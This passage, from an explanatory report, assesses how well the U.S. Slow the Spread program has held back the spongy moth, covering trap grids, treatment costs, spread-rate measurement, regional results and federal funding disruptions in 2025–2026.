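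A faulty batch of the liquid product provides an accidental test of those scores. The program has used only this product since 2017, but in 2018 trials it no longer reduced trap catches by the required 90 percent, and a modified version also failed in 2019. The mixture had become too thin and formed too few large droplets. A droplet with twice the diameter has four times the surface but eight times the volume, so it releases its scent more slowly and lasts longer. A thicker version passed in 2020.

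Aircraft treated about 240,000 hectares with the product in 2018 and 2019. The program's success rate for mating disruption was at least 84 percent in both years. Sparse colonies may die out even when treatment falls short of the standard, or the index may be too crude to detect the difference.

*Evaluating the success of treatments that slow spread of an invasive insect* (Walter, Rodenberg and colleagues, 2021) examines conditions that affect treatment success. Success varied between states and years and was highest in small blocks isolated from other moth populations. It tended to be lower where the forest canopy was open, possibly because aircraft have trouble distributing the treatment evenly there. The researchers stress the value of finding colonies early.

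Onufrieva reports a conflicting pattern for mating disruption alone, with more failures in small blocks and on hilly land. The two findings may differ because a small colony is easier to eliminate, but a small block is harder to cover evenly with scent. If so, managers should find colonies while they are small but avoid drawing the treatment block too tightly around them.

### Missed colonies and false alarms

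Detection failed most clearly in 2012 and 2013. Federal funding had fallen, and the program saved money by widening the trap grid from 2 km to 3 km throughout the action area. The number of traps fell from a peak of 86,250 in 2005 to 46,403 in 2013. Coleman and Liebhold report that the wider grid was ineffective at detecting new colonies.

This is partly because no point on a 2 km grid is more than 1.4 km from the nearest trap, so a male that flies 1.6 km can reach one from anywhere. On a 3 km grid, the farthest points are 2.1 km from a trap, and about 14 percent of the land is more than 1.6 km from one. The wider grid also has less than half as many traps per square kilometer, so even a male within range of a trap is less likely to come close to one.

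In 2014 the program restored the 2 km grid in the inner half of the action area and kept the 3 km grid in the outer half, where crews have more time to find colonies before the front arrives. This layout uses about 15,000 fewer traps than a 2 km grid throughout and saves about $1.17 million a year, with no measurable loss of effectiveness.

To tell whether a grid has become too wide, managers need to look for colonies that are already large when traps first detect them, which suggests that earlier surveys missed them. A drop in the number of flagged areas is not a reliable sign. The number has generally fallen since 2011, but in 2012 the program also changed how the algorithm identifies these areas.

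Traps can also give false alarms when wind carries males in from the main infestation. Several signs help managers recognize them:

- Catches are low and fairly even over a wide area, whereas a colony usually produces a few high catches surrounded by lower ones.
- Males appear before or after the local moths should be flying. Program staff predict the local flight period from temperature records.
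- A finer grid the next year finds no center.

Traps that record the time of each catch can make the second sign easier to see. Researchers tested 352 of them from 2004 to 2008. Males typically flew for about 24 days at a given place, but one record showed a flight period of 93 days, which suggests that some of the moths had developed in a different climate.

Waiting for a clearer signal is also risky, especially in the north. The algorithm commonly recommends not treating colonies there that have about five moths per trap, but managers in Wisconsin often treat them anyway because sparse colonies in the state are more likely to survive. The program has discussed changing the algorithm to account for this but had not done so by 2023.

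If crews left a colony with five moths per trap untreated and it grew fivefold every year, as in the earlier invented example, it would have 25 per trap after one year and 125 after two. By then it would be too dense for mating disruption, and crews would have to use Btk. But treating every weak signal would be wasteful, since many sparse colonies die out on their own. The best time to act therefore depends on both the catch and the local Allee threshold.

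Lures release scent at different rates in Minnesota and North Carolina, so traps in the two states could catch different numbers of moths from equally dense populations. An empty trap is also weak evidence that an area has no moths. In northern Wisconsin, Contarini and colleagues sometimes found mated females where the traps had caught no males.

### The cost of searching and treating

From 2000 to 2020 a trap cost an average of $66.96 a year, including setting, checking and collecting it and a share of the program's overhead. The cost rose from $47.00 in 2001 to $101.42 in 2020. Most of the direct cost comes from getting people to the site. In the pilot project, Mayo and colleagues found that trappers' labor and vehicles made up about 90 percent of the direct cost.

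Coleman and Liebhold's review gives the average cost of treatment as $12.96 per 0.04 hectares, which must be a misprint. At that price, treating 179,000 hectares would cost about $58 million a year, over ten times the $5.47 million the program spent on treatment. An acre is 0.4 hectares, and at $12.96 an acre the total would be about $5.7 million, close to the actual spending, so the correct average is about $32 per hectare.

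The cost depends heavily on the method. The table converts Tobin's prices for 2000–2006 from acres to hectares.

| Treatment | Cost per hectare |
|---|---|
| Mating disruption, 15 grams per hectare | $21 |
| Mating disruption, 37.5 grams per hectare | $34 |
| Btk, one standard application | $54 |
| Btk, two standard applications | $109 |

Searching land is far cheaper than treating it. A 2 km grid has one trap for every 400 hectares and costs about 17 cents per hectare. Treating the whole action area at $32 per hectare would cost more than $700 million a year, so the program relies on traps to find where treatment is needed.

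A finer grid, with traps 500 meters apart, costs about $2.70 per hectare, or 8 percent of the average cost of treatment. Delimiting a suspected colony therefore saves money if managers can then leave out more than about 8 percent of the land they would otherwise have treated. It can also show that there is no colony to treat.

### One colony from first catch to clearance

Sharov, Leonard and colleagues describe how crews detect a colony in the first year, delimit it in the second and treat it in the third. The table shows a hypothetical colony over those three years and the next two. The colony began when someone unknowingly brought firewood carrying egg masses to a campground 60 km ahead of the front.

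| Year | What the traps catch | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One trap on the regular grid catches 6 males, and its neighbors catch none | The algorithm flags the area, and managers decide to delimit it |
| 2 | A grid of 64 traps, 500 meters apart, catches up to 18 males per trap near the campground and none at its edges | Crews find no egg masses, and managers plan mating disruption on 900 hectares |
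| 3 | Traps in the block would be unreliable because of the scent | An aircraft applies 15 grams of scent per hectare in June |
| 4 | 36 traps in the treated block catch one male | Managers score the treatment as a success |
| 5 | The regular grid catches no males | The area returns to routine trapping |

At the average prices above, the two fine grids cost about $6,700 and the treatment about $18,500, for a total of roughly $25,000. Much of the elimination happens unseen. In year 3 the scent keeps most females from mating, and in year 4 the few moths left have trouble finding one another. The empty traps in year 5 are stronger evidence of elimination than the single catch in year 4, because less scent remains to keep surviving males from finding the traps.

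The finer grid in year 2 also lets managers change course. If the six males had blown in from elsewhere, the program would probably have found no center, and it would have spent about $4,300 on traps instead of $18,500 on an unnecessary treatment. If the program had found egg masses, managers would probably have chosen Btk for the center of the colony. Two applications of Btk would have cost about five times as much per hectare as the scent, but over a much smaller area.

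## Measuring how much the front slowed

Crews score treatments in individual blocks of forest, but the Slow the Spread program aims to slow the whole front. By its own measure, it has succeeded. The front advanced an average of 2.6 km a year between 2000 and 2020, 87 percent less than the 19.6 km a year that the program uses as the historical rate. How much of that reduction the program caused depends on how fast the front would have moved without it.

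### From trap catches to a spread rate

The yearly spread rate is the distance the 10-moth line moves from one autumn to the next. The line moves unevenly, so the program divides the front into 12 zones, from the Upper Peninsula of Michigan to the coast of North Carolina, and calculates a rate for each. Suppose that in one zone the line has moved forward by 9, 5 and 4 km at three places and back by 2 and 6 km at two others. The spread rate for that zone is the average of these movements, 2 km a year.

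Ecologists call this method boundary displacement. Tobin, Liebhold and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it on the spongy moth along with two other methods:

- With square-root area regression, researchers convert the invaded area *A* into the radius of a circle of the same size, √(*A*/π), and measure how fast the radius grows. If the area grows from 31,400 to 45,200 square kilometers in ten years, the radius grows from 100 to 120 km, or 2 km a year.
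- With distance regression, they compare how far places are from the starting point with the dates when the invader first turned up there. If it reached counties 200 km away in 1950 and counties 400 km away in 1960, it spread 20 km a year.

These two methods can use county records of the moth, which go back to 1900. The large trap grids needed for boundary displacement began only in 1981, and only in some areas, so earlier rates have to come from county records. Tobin, Liebhold and Roberts (2007), in *Comparison of methods for estimating the spread of a non-indigenous species*, found that overall spread rates from county records did not differ substantially from those based on trap grids, so comparing a historical rate with a recent one is reasonable. Trap catches often show a retreat, but county records seldom do, because a county usually stays on the list once the moth has reached it.

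Researchers can also fit the line in several ways. Sharov, Roberts and colleagues (1995), in *Gypsy moth (Lepidoptera: Lymantriidae) spread in the central Appalachians*, tried three methods on five years of data from 5.18 million hectares of Virginia and West Virginia. In one, a computer divides the land into cells and looks for the boundary that leaves the fewest cells on the wrong side. A cell is on the wrong side if it has many moths but is ahead of the boundary, or few moths but is behind it.

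### Why the front can move backward

The front is the line where moths reach a set density, so it moves backward whenever catches near it fall, even if no colony has died out. Suppose catches drop tenfold with every 25 km ahead of the main infestation. If a bad spring halves the number of moths everywhere, the line where traps catch ten males moves back by 25 km × log₁₀(2), or about 7.5 km. A good year that doubles the number moves it forward by the same distance.

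Indiana's figures show how large these swings can be. The table combines the line's yearly movement across the state (State of Indiana, 2026) with average catches in four northern counties (State of Indiana, 2025).

| Year | Jasper | Marshall | Porter | Starke | Movement of Indiana's 10-moth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13 | 4.03 | 6.45 | 2.39 | – |
| 2022 | 0.13 | 1.48 | 4.78 | 0.99 | 12.8 km back |
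| 2023 | 1.72 | 4.21 | 5.92 | 2.85 | 17.4 km forward |
| 2024 | 0.52 | 3.11 | 5.07 | 0.72 | 13.6 km back |

Catches rose in all four counties in the year the line jumped forward and fell in all four the year after. The line moved back and forth by a total of nearly 44 km in three years but ended only 9 km behind where it started. A single year's rate is therefore nearly useless for measuring the program's effect, and even a four-year average can depend heavily on which years it includes.

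Leftover scent from mating disruption could also distort the measurement, but it probably has little effect on the line, because crews treat only a small part of the action area and mostly work where traps already catch fewer than ten moths.

### The historical baseline

The moth has spread at varying speeds since it escaped. *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America*, a Forest Service web page, gives the rates that Liebhold and colleagues published in 1992.

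| Period | Spread rate |
|---|---|
| 1900–1915 | 9.5 km a year |
| 1916–1965 | 2.8 km a year |
| 1966–1989 | 20.9 km a year |

The program's baseline of 19.6 km a year is close to the rate for the last of these periods. Coleman and Liebhold explain that the baseline is the average of two mid-range estimates, one from the 1992 study and one from Sharov and Liebhold's 1998 paper. The program aims for less than 7.8 km a year, which is 60 percent below the baseline.

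The choice of baseline matters because the moth spread slowly in the middle period. Tobin's *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications* gives historical rates from 2.6 to 21.1 km a year, so the average rate under the program equals the slowest earlier rate. The next table shows how the reduction changes with the baseline.

| Baseline | Spread rate | Reduction implied by 2.6 km a year |
|---|---|---|
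| 1966–1989 | 20.9 km a year | 88% |
| The program's baseline | 19.6 km a year | 87% |
| Tobin's lower estimate of the rate without a program | 17 km a year | 85% |
| Average for 1900–1989, weighted by years | 8.8 km a year | 70% |
| 1916–1965 | 2.8 km a year | 7% |

The most recent period is still the most sensible starting point. The first two barrier zones operated for about half of the years between 1916 and 1965 and may be one reason the moth spread so slowly then. The front was also still in the Northeast, whereas by the 1980s it was moving into the oak forests of the Appalachians, where Perry had found no natural obstacle. But the moth might not have kept up its speed of the 1970s and 1980s for another 20 years, since its speed had already changed severalfold twice.

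### Results by region, 2000–2020

The average of 2.6 km a year has a standard error of 1.8 km, which reflects how much the rate varied from year to year. If the yearly rates were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 6 km a year. The whole interval is below the goal of 7.8, so year-to-year variation is unlikely to explain why the average was below the goal.

The program missed its goal in five of those years. The front's yearly movement ranged from a retreat of 9.7 km in 2004 to an advance of 18 km in 2008, which coincided with large outbreaks behind the front. Three-year averages smooth out some of this variation, and they exceeded the target only three times. The program met its goal every year from 2013 to 2020.

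The front advanced 9.62 km a year in the north and 1.63 km a year in the south, but retreated 2.31 km a year in the center. The table compares Coleman and Liebhold's average for each zone with the baseline. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the front retreated.

| Zone | Spread rate (km a year) | Standard error | Reduction from 19.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | | | |
| Upper Peninsula of Michigan | 12.2 | 9.0 | 38% |
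| Northern Wisconsin, Minnesota | 14.5 | 7.2 | 26% |
| Central Wisconsin, Minnesota | 8.5 | 4.5 | 57% |
| Southern Wisconsin, northern Iowa | 11.1 | 3.9 | 43% |
| **Center** | | | |
| Illinois | −4.4 | 5.2 | 122% |
| Indiana | −0.9 | 2.6 | 104% |
| Western Ohio | −1.6 | 3.3 | 108% |
| Eastern Ohio, Kentucky | −3.0 | 3.7 | 115% |
| **South** | | | |
| West Virginia, Kentucky, eastern Tennessee, western Virginia | 4.2 | 1.7 | 78% |
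| Central Virginia, North Carolina | 3.0 | 2.5 | 85% |
| Eastern Virginia, North Carolina | 1.0 | 4.7 | 95% |
| Appalachian Mountains | 5.7 | 1.7 | 71% |

Eight of the twelve zones met the goal of slowing the front by 60 percent, but none of the four northern zones did. The front slowed by about 51 percent across the north as a whole, though this estimate is uncertain. The northern average has a standard error of 4.13, so the data are compatible with anything from an almost stationary front to one moving nearly as fast as the baseline.

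The national average therefore doesn't show the regional shortfall, because the retreat in the center offsets it. The average also depends on how the program combines its zones. A plain average of the 12 rates in the table is 4.2 km a year, a reduction of 79 percent. The published average is lower, presumably because it gives some zones more weight than others.

The north also received the most treatment, about 88,000 hectares a year, which is roughly as much as the other two regions combined. Managers send crews where the moth is spreading, so comparing heavily treated regions with lightly treated ones can't show whether the program works.

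### Spread since 2020

The front seems to have sped up after 2020. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Spongy moth a growing forest health threat, keeping managers on their toes* (2023), Tom Coleman, the program's manager, reported higher spread rates and said that outbreaks farther east were pushing moths into the area the program manages. Five months later, the agency's *Slowing the spread* (2023) reported an 83 percent reduction from the historical rate.

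The small drop from 87 to 83 percent may reflect two poor years. A reduction of 83 percent corresponds to an average advance of 3.3 km a year. If that is the average for 2000–2022, the front must have advanced about 11 km a year in 2021 and 2022, well above the goal, to raise the long-term figure so much.

Wisconsin was then in the middle of its most destructive outbreak, which began in 2019 and peaked in 2023. In 2022 the moth spread at a moderate rate in the southwest and west-central parts of the state but faster than usual in the northwest, according to *Spongy Moth Population Increases for Third Consecutive Year in Wisconsin*, a notice from the state's agriculture department (DATCP). The statewide average fell from 40.8 moths per trap in 2023 to 24 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, when DATCP's *Field Notes* (2025) declared the outbreak over.

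In Indiana the line advanced 0.6 km in 2025. Over the four years from 2022 it retreated by an average of 2.1 km a year, much as the central region as a whole had in the previous two decades. The state nevertheless assumes an advance of 7.8 km a year when it estimates the program's benefits.

### The Appalachian comparison

The best early evidence that removing satellite colonies slows the moth comes from the Appalachians, where Sharov and Liebhold measured a 59 percent decline in its rate of spread after crews began eliminating isolated colonies in 1990.

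This comparison has two advantages over the national one. It covers a single region, so the forest and climate were broadly the same before and after. The measured slowdown is also close to the 54 percent predicted by the colony-founding model, which gives a specific reason to expect a reduction of that size.

Its main weakness is the lack of an untreated front for comparison. Anything else that changed in the Appalachians around 1990 could have contributed to the decline. Chance could have contributed too, because the moth spreads in surges. An agency is most likely to start a program when an invader is advancing quickly, and a front that has just surged will often slow by itself.

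### Farmland, heat and disease

Some of the land in the front's path since 2000 would have slowed the moth even without treatment. The border between Illinois and Indiana is mostly farmland, where the trees that the caterpillars eat grow in small, scattered patches. Coleman and Liebhold report that colonies rarely establish themselves there and are comparatively easy to contain when they do. Much of the central region's slow spread could therefore be due to its landscape. The landscape and the treatments may also work together if crews use the gaps between patches, as Lampert and Liebhold proposed.

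However, a lack of trees explains a retreat less well than a slowdown. The moth had already established itself in parts of Ohio before it disappeared from them, and the inner edge of the action area there has moved back about 90 km into land that was under quarantine. Coleman and Liebhold say that treatments eliminated the moth from south-central Ohio, which has more continuous forest than much of the region. The Ohio retreat is therefore some of the better evidence that the program works, although disease or weather could have contributed.

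Heat is a more convincing alternative explanation on the coastal plain, where Patrick Tobin and colleagues in 2014 linked the moth's retreat to summer temperatures above the range in which it grows best. Walter and Liebhold describe later experiments that supported the link. Extreme heat made eggs less likely to hatch, disrupted caterpillars' growth and killed some of them. Crews have also carried out few treatments in eastern Virginia, so the program can explain little of the low spread rate in that zone, 1 km a year.

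In northern Wisconsin and Minnesota, the cold has held the moth back less than researchers expected, perhaps because snow insulates the eggs from the coldest air. The moth's natural spread there may therefore have been faster than the program's planners assumed. If so, the 51 percent reduction understates how much the program slowed the moth.

The Japanese fungus *Entomophaga maimaiga*, found in Connecticut in 1989, is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown because the Appalachian front began to slow at almost the same time. Coleman has called it "probably the best population control we have". Wisconsin DATCP (2024) credited the fungus and a virus with the 46 percent fall in moth catches that year. If catches near the 10-moth line fell by the same percentage, and dropped tenfold with every 25 km of distance as in the earlier example, the line would have moved back nearly 7 km without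 any treatment.

The colony-founding model gives an idea of how deadly the fungus would have to be to explain the whole decline. The fungus could reduce the number of new colonies by killing moths in the main infestation, but halving that number slows the front by only 8 percent in the simplified version of the model. Killing caterpillars in the satellite colonies slows the front much more, because it reduces the colonies' growth every year.

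| Yearly growth of a satellite colony | Spread rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 19.9 km a year | – |
| Fourfold | 17.5 km a year | 12% |
| Threefold | 14.3 km a year | 28% |
| Twofold | 9.6 km a year | 52% |

To slow the front by 59 percent without help from crews, the fungus would have to reduce yearly growth from fivefold to about 1.8-fold. That would mean killing nearly two-thirds of the insects that would otherwise have survived, every year and in sparse colonies as well as dense ones. This seems unlikely, since the fungus depends on cool, wet springs. A smaller contribution is quite plausible, and killing a fifth of the insects each year would slow the front by 12 percent.

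The fungus also did not prevent Wisconsin's record outbreak, and the northern front kept advancing by almost 10 km a year while the fungus was present. It can end outbreaks, but it has not stopped the moth from spreading into good habitat.

### A single baseline for different regions

Farmland and heat also make the baseline doubtful. The program applies the same 19.6 km a year to Illinois farmland, Appalachian oak forest and the Carolina coast. Each region should have its own baseline, especially since Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues found that the Allee effect differs between regions. If a front would have moved only 5 km a year across farmland without treatment and now stands still, treatment accounts for at most 5 km of the 19.6 km difference from the baseline.

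A rough way to allow for this is to leave out the zones where habitat or heat is an obvious alternative explanation. Excluding the four central zones and the one on the eastern coastal plain, the simple average of the remaining seven is 8.5 km a year, which is 57 percent below the baseline and slightly short of the program's goal. This is a strict test of the program because it discards the retreat in Ohio. Even so, spread was still substantially slower than the baseline in the regions where the moth should have spread most easily.

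The Appalachian Mountains zone is the most informative of these because its forest resembles the land where the moth was advancing quickly in the 1980s and its rate is one of the most precisely measured. The front there has moved 5.7 km a year, which is 53 to 89 percent below the baseline, allowing for the standard error. Disease may explain part of the slowdown, but heat and a shortage of trees are unlikely to.

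### What an untreated front would have done

A direct test would compare the treated front with a similar untreated stretch. No such study of the national program seems to have been published, nor does any statistical estimate of where the front would have gone without treatment. The Maryland project in the 1980s had a comparison area, but moths were too scarce there for the comparison to work. Leaving a stretch of front untreated now would be costly, and moths from it would invade the areas on either side.

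The closest thing to a test came between 2007 and 2009, when the program narrowed the action area to save money. It restored the full width in 2010 because the moth was spreading faster where crews had stopped treating. That is the expected result if treatment had been slowing the moth. But the narrowing overlapped with the surge of 2008, so some of the acceleration might have happened anyway.

Comparing years gives mixed evidence on whether treating more colonies slows the front more. The front retreated most in 2004, when crews treated 210 colonies, the most in any year, and advanced fastest in 2008, when they treated 98, the fewest. This same-year pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because a scent treatment prevents mating in one summer and so reduces the number of adult moths only in the next. The treated area later fell from about 209,000 hectares in 2015 to 120,000 in 2020, yet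 the program still met its goal every year. Managers may have chosen their targets better, or natural causes may have been holding the moth back. The front's apparent acceleration in 2021 and 2022 could have been a delayed effect of the cuts in treatment, but the outbreaks in those years explain it at least as well.

Researchers could learn more from existing records because treatment began at different times in different places. Crews were eliminating colonies in Virginia and West Virginia by 1990, but did not start in most of Ohio, Indiana and Wisconsin until about 2000. Suppose that during the 1990s the treated front slowed from 20 to 8 km a year while the untreated front slowed from 20 to 15. The untreated front's drop of 5 km a year would be an estimate of the effect of the fungus and other shared causes. The treated front slowed by 12 km a year, so the remaining 7 would be the effect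 of the program. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, would have to allow for differences in forest and climate between the regions, but county records cover both regions, and Tobin and colleagues showed that such records give reasonable spread rates.

The State of Indiana's 2026 analysis cites research by Sonia Bruck, a Forest Service economist, that puts the spread rate without the program at 12.2 miles (19.6 km) a year, exactly the old baseline. This would be strong support for the baseline if Bruck had reached the number independently, but her estimate may simply repeat it. An analysis by the State of Indiana (2024) already assumed that the program slowed the front by 7.3 miles a year, which is 60 percent of 12.2, so the 12.2 figure was in use at least two years before the 2026 analysis.

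The federal quarantine is a less serious complication because it was already in force during the baseline period. It can explain the decline since 1990 only if it became more effective. However, Coleman and Liebhold think the program would stop working without the quarantine and the eradication of colonies beyond the action area. The benefits of slowing the front are therefore partly due to those efforts, and their costs are part of the cost of slowing it.

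The evidence suggests that removing satellite colonies has slowed the moth considerably. A reasonable estimate for continuous oak forest is a reduction of about half. The model predicted a similar figure, the Appalachian front slowed by slightly more after treatment began, and the effect has lasted for two decades. The front moved 87 percent more slowly than the baseline, but the program probably caused only part of that slowdown.

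### The map without the program

Coleman and Liebhold's review includes a map of where the moth might be without the program. The map starts from the position of the action area in 2000 and moves the invasion outward at 19.6 km a year, or about 390 km in 20 years. By 2020 the moth would have occupied all of Wisconsin, Indiana, Ohio, Virginia and North Carolina, and most of Minnesota, Iowa, Illinois and Tennessee. It would also have reached Missouri, Georgia and South Carolina.

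The map assumes that the moth would have kept spreading at the baseline rate of 19.6 km a year, so it provides no further evidence that the program worked. It is least believable in eastern North Carolina, where the projected front crosses the hot coastal plain at full speed. The real front has barely advanced there, even though little treatment was done. The projected spread is probably also too fast across the farmland of Illinois and Indiana. The map is more believable in northern Wisconsin and Minnesota, where the moth has advanced by 14.5 km a year even with the program.

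The estimate of how much land the program has protected depends heavily on the assumed speed of the front without the program. In 2000 the inner edge of the action area was 2,157 km long. A front advancing at 19.6 km a year instead of 2.6 would have covered another 733,000 square kilometers by 2020. At 8.8 km a year, the average for 1900–1989, it would have covered another 267,000, an area about the size of Colorado.

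## What makes a barrier fail

In 2008 the spongy moth's front advanced an average of 18.0 km, only 8 percent less than the baseline of 19.6 km. Outbreaks were occurring behind the front, and the Slow the Spread program had cut its action area to the narrowest in its history. A barrier can fail because too many insects arrive or because crews do too little. Barriers against other species have failed because the invader was too hard to find or too easy to transport.

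### Surges from behind the front

Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2006 that outbreaks cause surges by bringing new colonies above the Allee threshold. If so, a moderate increase in arrivals can produce a large increase in lasting colonies.

In an invented example, new arrivals produce an average of four adult females at each campground ahead of the front, and a colony needs at least ten to survive. If the number varies randomly according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, each campground has a 0.8 percent chance of a lasting colony. An outbreak that doubles the average to eight raises the chance to 28 percent, about 35 times as high. The real difference is probably smaller because arrivals come in clumps, and a single egg mass can hold enough eggs to start a colony even in a quiet year.

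Walter and colleagues found in 2015 that surges tend to follow outbreaks by a year. Managers can therefore use maps of stripped forest to see where the danger is about a year before the traps show it. The program settles its trap sites in mid-February, so managers have time to add traps around campgrounds and sawmills ahead of an outbreak.

Storms give much less warning, because the males they carry turn up in traps the same summer. The storms across Lake Michigan that Frank and colleagues studied in 2013 blew against the prevailing winds. Researchers generally think such events are rarer elsewhere, but their true frequency is unknown, according to Coleman and Liebhold's review. Managers cannot prevent them and can only set a finer grid of traps the next year to see whether the males have left a colony behind.

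The 2008 surge was strongest in the Midwest, where the front advanced 24.9 to 74.4 km in the fastest zones. Caterpillars drifting from tree to tree cannot move a front that far in a year. Either many insects arrived from elsewhere, or sparse populations already present grew over a wide area at once.

The evidence that outbreaks caused the surge is mixed. Average trap catches peaked in 2003, 2008 and 2013, but Coleman and Liebhold report that these peaks did not match the years of extensive outbreaks. Weather that favored the moth along much of the front could have raised catches even if no more moths than usual were arriving.

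A surge does lasting harm only if the new populations survive. In Indiana and Ohio, sparse populations surged forward in 2020, and most were still there in 2021. Catches that stay high for a second year are therefore a more serious warning than a single large jump.

Suppressing outbreaks near the front could reduce the surges that start there. Tobin warned in 2008 that the moth might spread faster without these suppression programs, because new introductions seem to be more frequent after outbreaks. States pay for this work separately from Slow the Spread, and the amount varies greatly. Pennsylvania planned to treat about 1,250 hectares of state woodland in 2026, down from more than 30,000 in 2025 and about 92,000 in 2024, according to WPXI's *Targeted aerial treatment begins to mitigate spongy moth, fall cankerworm* (2026). The state attributes the decline to successful suppression, and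 a smaller program is not a concern if there are fewer moths to treat.

A shortage of money is more worrying. The moth did major damage in Morgan County, West Virginia, in 2024. Federal funds had previously covered up to half the cost of spraying private land there, but Kate Evans reported in *The Morgan Messenger* that landowners were unlikely to get that help the following spring. In 2025, the moth stripped trees on about 27,900 hectares across five counties, including Morgan, according to the West Virginia Department of Agriculture.

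Inspections can also reduce the number of egg masses that leave an outbreak area. The program's regulatory committee identifies and makes agreements with lumber yards, nurseries and other businesses that might ship them. The committee has received an average of about $208,000 a year, roughly 2 percent of the program's total funding.

### Lapses in effort

The program narrowed its action area after federal funding fell by $1.7 million to $1.9 million. Managers cut the width from 100 km to 90 km in 2007 and to 80 km in 2008, then widened it to 90 km in 2009. They removed land along the inner edge, next to the main infestation. Crews there switched from looking for colonies to mostly measuring spread, with fewer traps and little treatment.

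Managers restored the full width in 2010 because the moth was spreading faster in the land they had given up. But the narrowing probably explains only a small part of the 2008 surge. The front advanced 15 km more that year than the 2000–2020 average, and by Tobin's estimates the narrowing added about 3 km.

The lapse was easier to detect because the program kept some traps on the land it had excluded. An agency that has to cut treatment can learn how the cut affects the spread by continuing to monitor the untreated land. If spread speeds up there but not on neighboring land that crews still treat, the agency has good reason to restore treatment.

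A lapse in one state can also harm its neighbors. Suppose, in another invented example, that eliminating a colony near a state border costs $25,000 and prevents $100,000 of damage, $20,000 of it in the state with the colony and $80,000 in the state next door. The treatment is worthwhile for the two states together, but the first state would lose $5,000 if it paid the full cost. If federal money covers three-quarters of the cost, the first state pays only $6,250 and gains $13,750 overall.

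Between 2000 and 2020 the Forest Service contributed $182.6 million to the spongy moth program, and the states contributed $52.4 million, or 22 percent of the total. The Forest Service gives most of its money for trapping and treatment to the Slow the Spread Foundation, a nonprofit run by the participating states, which divides the money among those states. The foundation's founders copied this structure from a federal campaign against the cotton boll weevil.

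The U.S. Forest Service's December 2007 briefing, *Slowing the Spread of Gypsy Moth*, explains that the foundation chooses where crews work by biological need, not by whether matching funds are available. The foundation also hires trappers for states that cannot hire their own. The Forest Service arranges mating disruption for all the states under one contract, which lowers the price.

These arrangements make it less likely that one state's budget problems will leave a gap in the barrier, but they also make every state depend on the same federal grant. Federal funding peaked at $11 million in 2004 and fell to $7 million in 2018. Trapping and data management take about $4 million a year, so cuts mostly reduce treatment. Coleman and Liebhold also describe late grants as a significant problem. Managers need to know their budget by December because they must hire trappers, sign contracts and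 complete environmental reviews before the caterpillars hatch in spring.

### Federal funding and operations in 2025 and 2026

Federal money came too late for some treatments in 2025. On April 8 the Minnesota Department of Agriculture (2025) announced that it had canceled Btk treatment in 12 areas totaling about 1,110 hectares. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut* (2025), this was the first spring in two decades that the state did not spray.

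Mating disruption suffered less, probably because it happens later in the year and the Forest Service contracts the aircraft. In a June notice, the Minnesota Department of Agriculture (2025) postponed treatment of about 11,700 hectares in the southeast from mid-June to early July. Another operation went ahead on schedule that month (Minnesota Department of Agriculture, 2025). It covered about 33,900 hectares, according to KAXE's *yellow planes spray to disrupt invasive spongy moth mating* (2025).

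An emergency quarantine began on May 1 in part of Grand Rapids, a city in northern Minnesota with one of the canceled sites. The city attributed the quarantine to the canceled treatments. The quarantine limited the movement of firewood and other woody material and required people to inspect outdoor belongings before moving them.

Mark Abrahamson, who directs plant protection for the state, was more concerned about the summer trap survey. In WTIP's *Federal funding delays disrupt state management efforts for invasive spongy moths*, he explained that without the survey, managers would not know where to work the next year. If a colony grows fivefold every year, missing one treatment leaves it five times as large. Missing the survey too could delay treatment for a second year, leaving the colony 25 times as large. A program that has to choose between its survey and its spraying should therefore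 protect the survey.

Other states also cut back. Hillstrom (2025), in *Forest Health Update*, reported that Wisconsin had reduced its Slow the Spread work to a third of what it had planned for lack of federal funding. North Carolina postponed treatments in Currituck, Stokes and Surry counties, according to the N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Spongy moth treatments postponed for Eastern and Central North Carolina counties* (2025). Crews planned to monitor those sites more closely and treat individual trees in the worst places.

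Delaying treatment may have let moth numbers grow in North Carolina. In Currituck County, traps caught 437 males in 2024 and 850 in 2025, after the state had postponed treatment. In Haywood County, where crews did treat, the count fell from 2,656 to 637. Both counties' figures come from *NCDA&CS expects to treat spongy (gypsy) moth infestations in seven N.C. counties* (2026).

The contrast is in the expected direction, but two counties are weak evidence. Extra traps in Currituck would have caught more males even if the population had not grown. If crews used mating disruption in Haywood, leftover scent could have kept males out of the traps.

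The program continued in 2026. HigherGov (2026), a website that republishes federal spending records, lists a Forest Service grant of $4,709,103 to the foundation, starting on April 28. That is little more than half the average federal contribution in 2000–2020, but the two figures may not cover the same costs, since the Forest Service has also paid for some work outside its grants to the foundation. The start date is a clearer problem, because the foundation normally passes money to the states between February and April, and the first Btk treatments take place in April.

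The U.S. Forest Service's *invasive species* news page reports that the agency and its partners in 11 states completed the year's treatments. Wisconsin had planned to treat about 23,300 hectares at 18 sites, according to the Wisconsin Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection's *DATCP to Host Public Meetings on 2026 Spongy Moth Treatment Plans*. Michael Falk, who supervises the state's forest pest surveys, told Wisconsin Ag Connection that the 2025 survey had found scattered colonies in the otherwise uninfested west of the state. Carlton County (2026) announced that Minnesota had proposed mating disruption in 16 areas of four northern and eastern counties.

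The program's longer-term funding is less secure. Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that the president proposed eliminating the Forest Service's two budget lines for forest health management. Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the next request went further, proposing to end all funding for State, Private and Tribal Forestry, the branch that helps states and private landowners. Congress makes the final decision. Heller's *Forest chief bows to Congress on state and local grants* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of the Forest Service, Tom Schultz, promised senators that states would receive grants if Congress rejected the cuts.

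### Invaders that are harder to contain

A barrier would fail against some species even with more money. Tobin suggested that the method could suit other invaders that spread by stratified dispersal and have not yet filled their range. Managers would need an effective treatment and a way to detect sparse populations, and the benefits would have to exceed the costs.

Detection matters so much because satellite colonies can found colonies of their own. Let *f* be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds in a year, and *T* the average number of years before crews remove it. Each colony then leaves behind an average of

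*R* = *fT*

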